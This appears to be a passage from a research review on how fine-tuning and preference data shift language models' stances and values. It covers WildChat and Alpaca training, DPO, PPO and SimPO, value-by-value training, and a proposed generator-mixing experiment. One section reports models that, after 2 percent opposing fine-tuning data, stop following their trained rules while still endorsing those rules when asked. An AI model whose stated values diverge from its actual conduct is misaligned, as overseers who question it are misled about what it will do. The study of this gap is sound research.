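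The team fine-tuned four Llama and Qwen base models on example answers from either WildChat or the model-written Alpaca set. Of the texts related to the test questions, 72.3 percent in WildChat were neutral and 67 percent in Alpaca were supportive. The models' answers shifted in the same directions. On immigration, WildChat raised the smallest Llama model's probability of a neutral answer by 38 points, mostly in the first tenth of training. Alpaca raised the same model's probability of a supportive answer by 15 points and hardly changed its probability of a neutral one.

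So the stance labels predicted the direction of the change, although two datasets that also differ in many other ways are a very small test. A diversity score computed from the same labels would not have predicted it, because the score doesn't record which stance is most common. The effective number of stances is between 1.80 and 2.19 for WildChat and between 1.89 and 2.37 for Alpaca, depending on how the remaining texts divide between the other two stances. These ranges overlap, so the two datasets could be equally diverse and still push a model towards different stances. To predict the direction, a developer needs the share of texts that take each stance.

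### Why some preference pairs change little

Bhatia and colleagues next trained the models on preference pairs from two public datasets, UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF. They used three algorithms: PPO, which first trains a reward model on the pairs, and DPO and SimPO, which learn from the pairs directly. They report that stances hardly moved. This is true of abortion, where no average probability changed by more than 13 points with UltraFeedback, but less so of climate change, where support rose by 20 points with PPO and 27 with SimPO.

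Their explanation is that the preferred and rejected answers usually take similar stances and differ in length, tone or style. The mathematics of DPO shows why this matters. Each pair moves the model in proportion to

∇ln *P*(preferred answer) − ∇ln *P*(rejected answer).

In preference training, whatever the preferred and rejected answers share tends to cancel out. If the preferred answer is "Tell her gently" and the rejected one is "Tell her today", the model learns mainly to be gentle, because both answers recommend telling her.

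The diversity of all the answers in a preference dataset can't reveal this. In each of these three datasets, half the answers recommend telling the sister and half recommend silence:

| Preference pairs | Effective number of verdicts | "Tell" among preferred minus "tell" among rejected |
|---|---|---|
| One of each verdict, and the judge always prefers "tell" | 2 | 100 points |
| One of each verdict, and the judge prefers each equally often | 2 | 0 |
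| Both answers in a pair always agree | 2 | 0 |

Only the first dataset pushes the model consistently towards telling.

To test the explanation, Bhatia and colleagues had Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct write one supporting and one opposing answer to each of 9,453 prompts. In one version of the dataset, the supporting answer was always preferred, and in the other it was always rejected. With the first version, DPO raised the smallest Llama model's support on immigration by 53 points, and SimPO raised it by 15. With the second, DPO moved the model only part of the way towards opposition. PPO changed support by no more than 2 points with either version, probably because it penalises the model for moving away from its starting point. Weakening this penalty allowed larger changes.

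The same pairs produced changes from 0 to 53 points, depending on the algorithm. A score computed from the pairs alone is the same in all three cases, so it can predict the outcome only if the training method is specified.

### Training on one value at a time

Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, studied how training a model on one value changes its conduct on others. They selected 66 concrete values from Claude's constitution. Public preference datasets contained enough suitable pairs to make a 4,000-pair training set for 49 of these values, but not for the other 17. They also made a synthetic set of example answers for each value. They trained four base models on each of the 49 values separately, once with DPO on the pairs and once with the example answers.

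The tests were 11,188 scenarios in which two values recommend different actions. A language model scored how well each action fitted a value, which gave an average between 0 and 1. If this average is *a* before training and *a′* after it, the effect is

- (*a′* − *a*)/(1 − *a*) if it rises,
- (*a′* − *a*)/*a* if it falls.

For example, suppose training on honesty raises a model's score for fairness from 0.40 to 0.55. The effect is 0.15/0.60 = 0.25, so the training closed a quarter of the gap between 0.40 and 1.

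Liu and colleagues then tried to predict these effects from the similarity between values. Embeddings of the values' written descriptions barely predicted them, with a rank correlation of 0.05. Embeddings of answers that act on the value, minus those of answers that act against it, did much better with the same embedding model. The best methods used the model's internal activations while it processed such answers, and reached 0.45. No method that treats similarity as equal in both directions could have exceeded about 0.89, because training on honesty, for example, may affect fairness more than training on fairness affects honesty. A correlation of 0.45 is useful for choosing which combinations to test first, but it leaves most of the variation unexplained.

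The team also trained one model, Qwen-3-8B, on 64 combinations of six values. They defined the *coherence* of a combination as the average similarity between its values, which is one minus their mean pairwise distance. To test robustness, they inserted a message that went against the trained values into the conversation, as if the model had written it, and checked whether the model returned to those values. Robustness had a correlation of 0.43 with coherence measured using activations, and a nonsignificant 0.12 with coherence measured using descriptions.

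In this experiment, a more diverse set of values went with less robust conduct, unlike the G-Vendi result for mathematics, where diversity helped. One possible reason is that six similar values provide more examples of the same conduct than six unrelated ones. The experiment concerns the diversity of the values a developer wants to teach, so it doesn't imply that varied scenarios or wording would do harm.

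The activations may also help a developer choose categories for an effective number of values. Liu and colleagues sorted 266 values into four groups, which they call attunement, rigor, stewardship and integrity. This grouping matched the effects of training on the constitution's values better than two existing lists did. If training on one value has much the same effects as training on another, a developer could reasonably count the two as one.

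### Later training can override a corpus

In their main experiments, Baines and colleagues trained models on either Charter or Coin documents, then fine-tuned them on 8,192 assignments in which both rules select the same crew. On new cases where the rules disagreed, the largest model, GLM-4.5-Air, followed the Charter 90 percent of the time when trained on Charter documents and picked the cheapest crew 92 percent of the time when trained on Coin documents.

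The team then replaced 164 of the 8,192 examples, or 2 percent, with ones that favoured the opposite rule. The Charter model now followed the Charter only 13 percent of the time, and the Coin model picked the cheapest crew 46 percent of the time. Both versions of the Charter model had read the same documents, so any diversity score for those documents would be the same for both, and the drop from 90 to 13 percent came entirely from later training. In ordinary conversation, both versions still described and endorsed the Charter about equally often, so researchers who only asked the models about their values would have missed the change.

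Other results were less one-sided. The team reproduced an earlier experiment on a different kind of specification, fine-tuning a model with 2 percent opposing examples. The model misbehaved in 31 percent of cases if it had first been trained on documents about the specification, compared with 65 percent if it had not.

Models generalized weakly to rules that their fine-tuning data did not demonstrate. The team fine-tuned models on Charter decisions that depended on five of the Charter's seven clauses for choosing a crew, then tested them on the other two. The Charter documents raised the share of correct choices on those two clauses from 19 to 53 percent for GLM-4.5-Air and from 26 to 37 percent for Gemma 3 27B. The gain shrank when the team replaced documents that worked through cases on these clauses with an equal amount of general description. This suggests that worked cases matter, and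 whether a corpus includes them is a question of coverage more than of overall diversity.

These comparisons vary model size, the amount of text, the use of worked cases and later training, but they don't isolate document diversity or the mixture of generators. Comparing larger and smaller corpora doesn't isolate diversity either, because variety rises with size. Only versions of the Charter corpus with at least 12.5 million tokens included all 68 document types, and the largest version added documents from a different mixture of generators. Most conditions also used a single training run.

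### An experiment on the number of sources

None of these studies shows whether mixing generators changes a model's values when everything else is equal. Chen and colleagues did compare a mixture with a single generator, but they measured capabilities. An experiment on values would have to vary the number of generators and the diversity of verdicts separately:

| | Same verdict in all four answers to a prompt | Several verdicts among the four answers |
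|---|---|---|
| One generator | A | B |
| Four generators | C | D |

All conditions would use the same prompts, number of tokens, base model and training method. Each prompt would have several acceptable verdicts. A and C would have the same verdict on each prompt, and B and D would have the same mix of verdicts. In D, each generator would write every verdict equally often, so the verdict couldn't reveal the source. People who don't know the source would rate a sample for quality, and the developer would match the conditions on those ratings.

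The developer would run A and B once with each of the four generators, because the result for "one generator" would otherwise depend on which one was used. If the model trained on C behaves like the average of the four models trained on A, mixing has only blended the generators' effects. If its behavior falls outside the range of those four models, mixing has had some further effect.

A parallel experiment on judges would keep the pairs of answers fixed and change only the labels. In the first condition, one judge would label every pair. In the second, three judges would each label a third of the pairs. The answers in a pair would need to differ in their verdicts, since Bhatia and colleagues' results suggest that the labels might otherwise have little effect on stances. Having each judge label the same pairs more than once would show whether the judges are equally consistent.

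The tests should record what the trained models choose in unfamiliar conflicts and which stances they take when asked the same question many times. The developer should repeat the tests after further fine-tuning, which easily reversed the Charter results. Trained models pick up their generators' style, so whoever labels the stances should work from plain paraphrases of the answers.

Detecting small effects would also require many training runs. Suppose results from repeated runs of each condition have a standard deviation of 4 percentage points. With five runs per condition, the standard error of the difference between two conditions is 4 × √(2/5) ≈ 2.5 points, so a true difference of 2 points would be hard to detect. Reducing the standard error to 1 point would take 32 runs per condition.

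To test the diversity scores themselves, the developer would need dozens of corpora with intermediate mixtures and would have to record every score before training. If the models trained on A and C behave alike but differently from those trained on B and D, the number of generators matters only when it changes the verdicts. The developer could then get the same effect by asking one generator for several verdicts.
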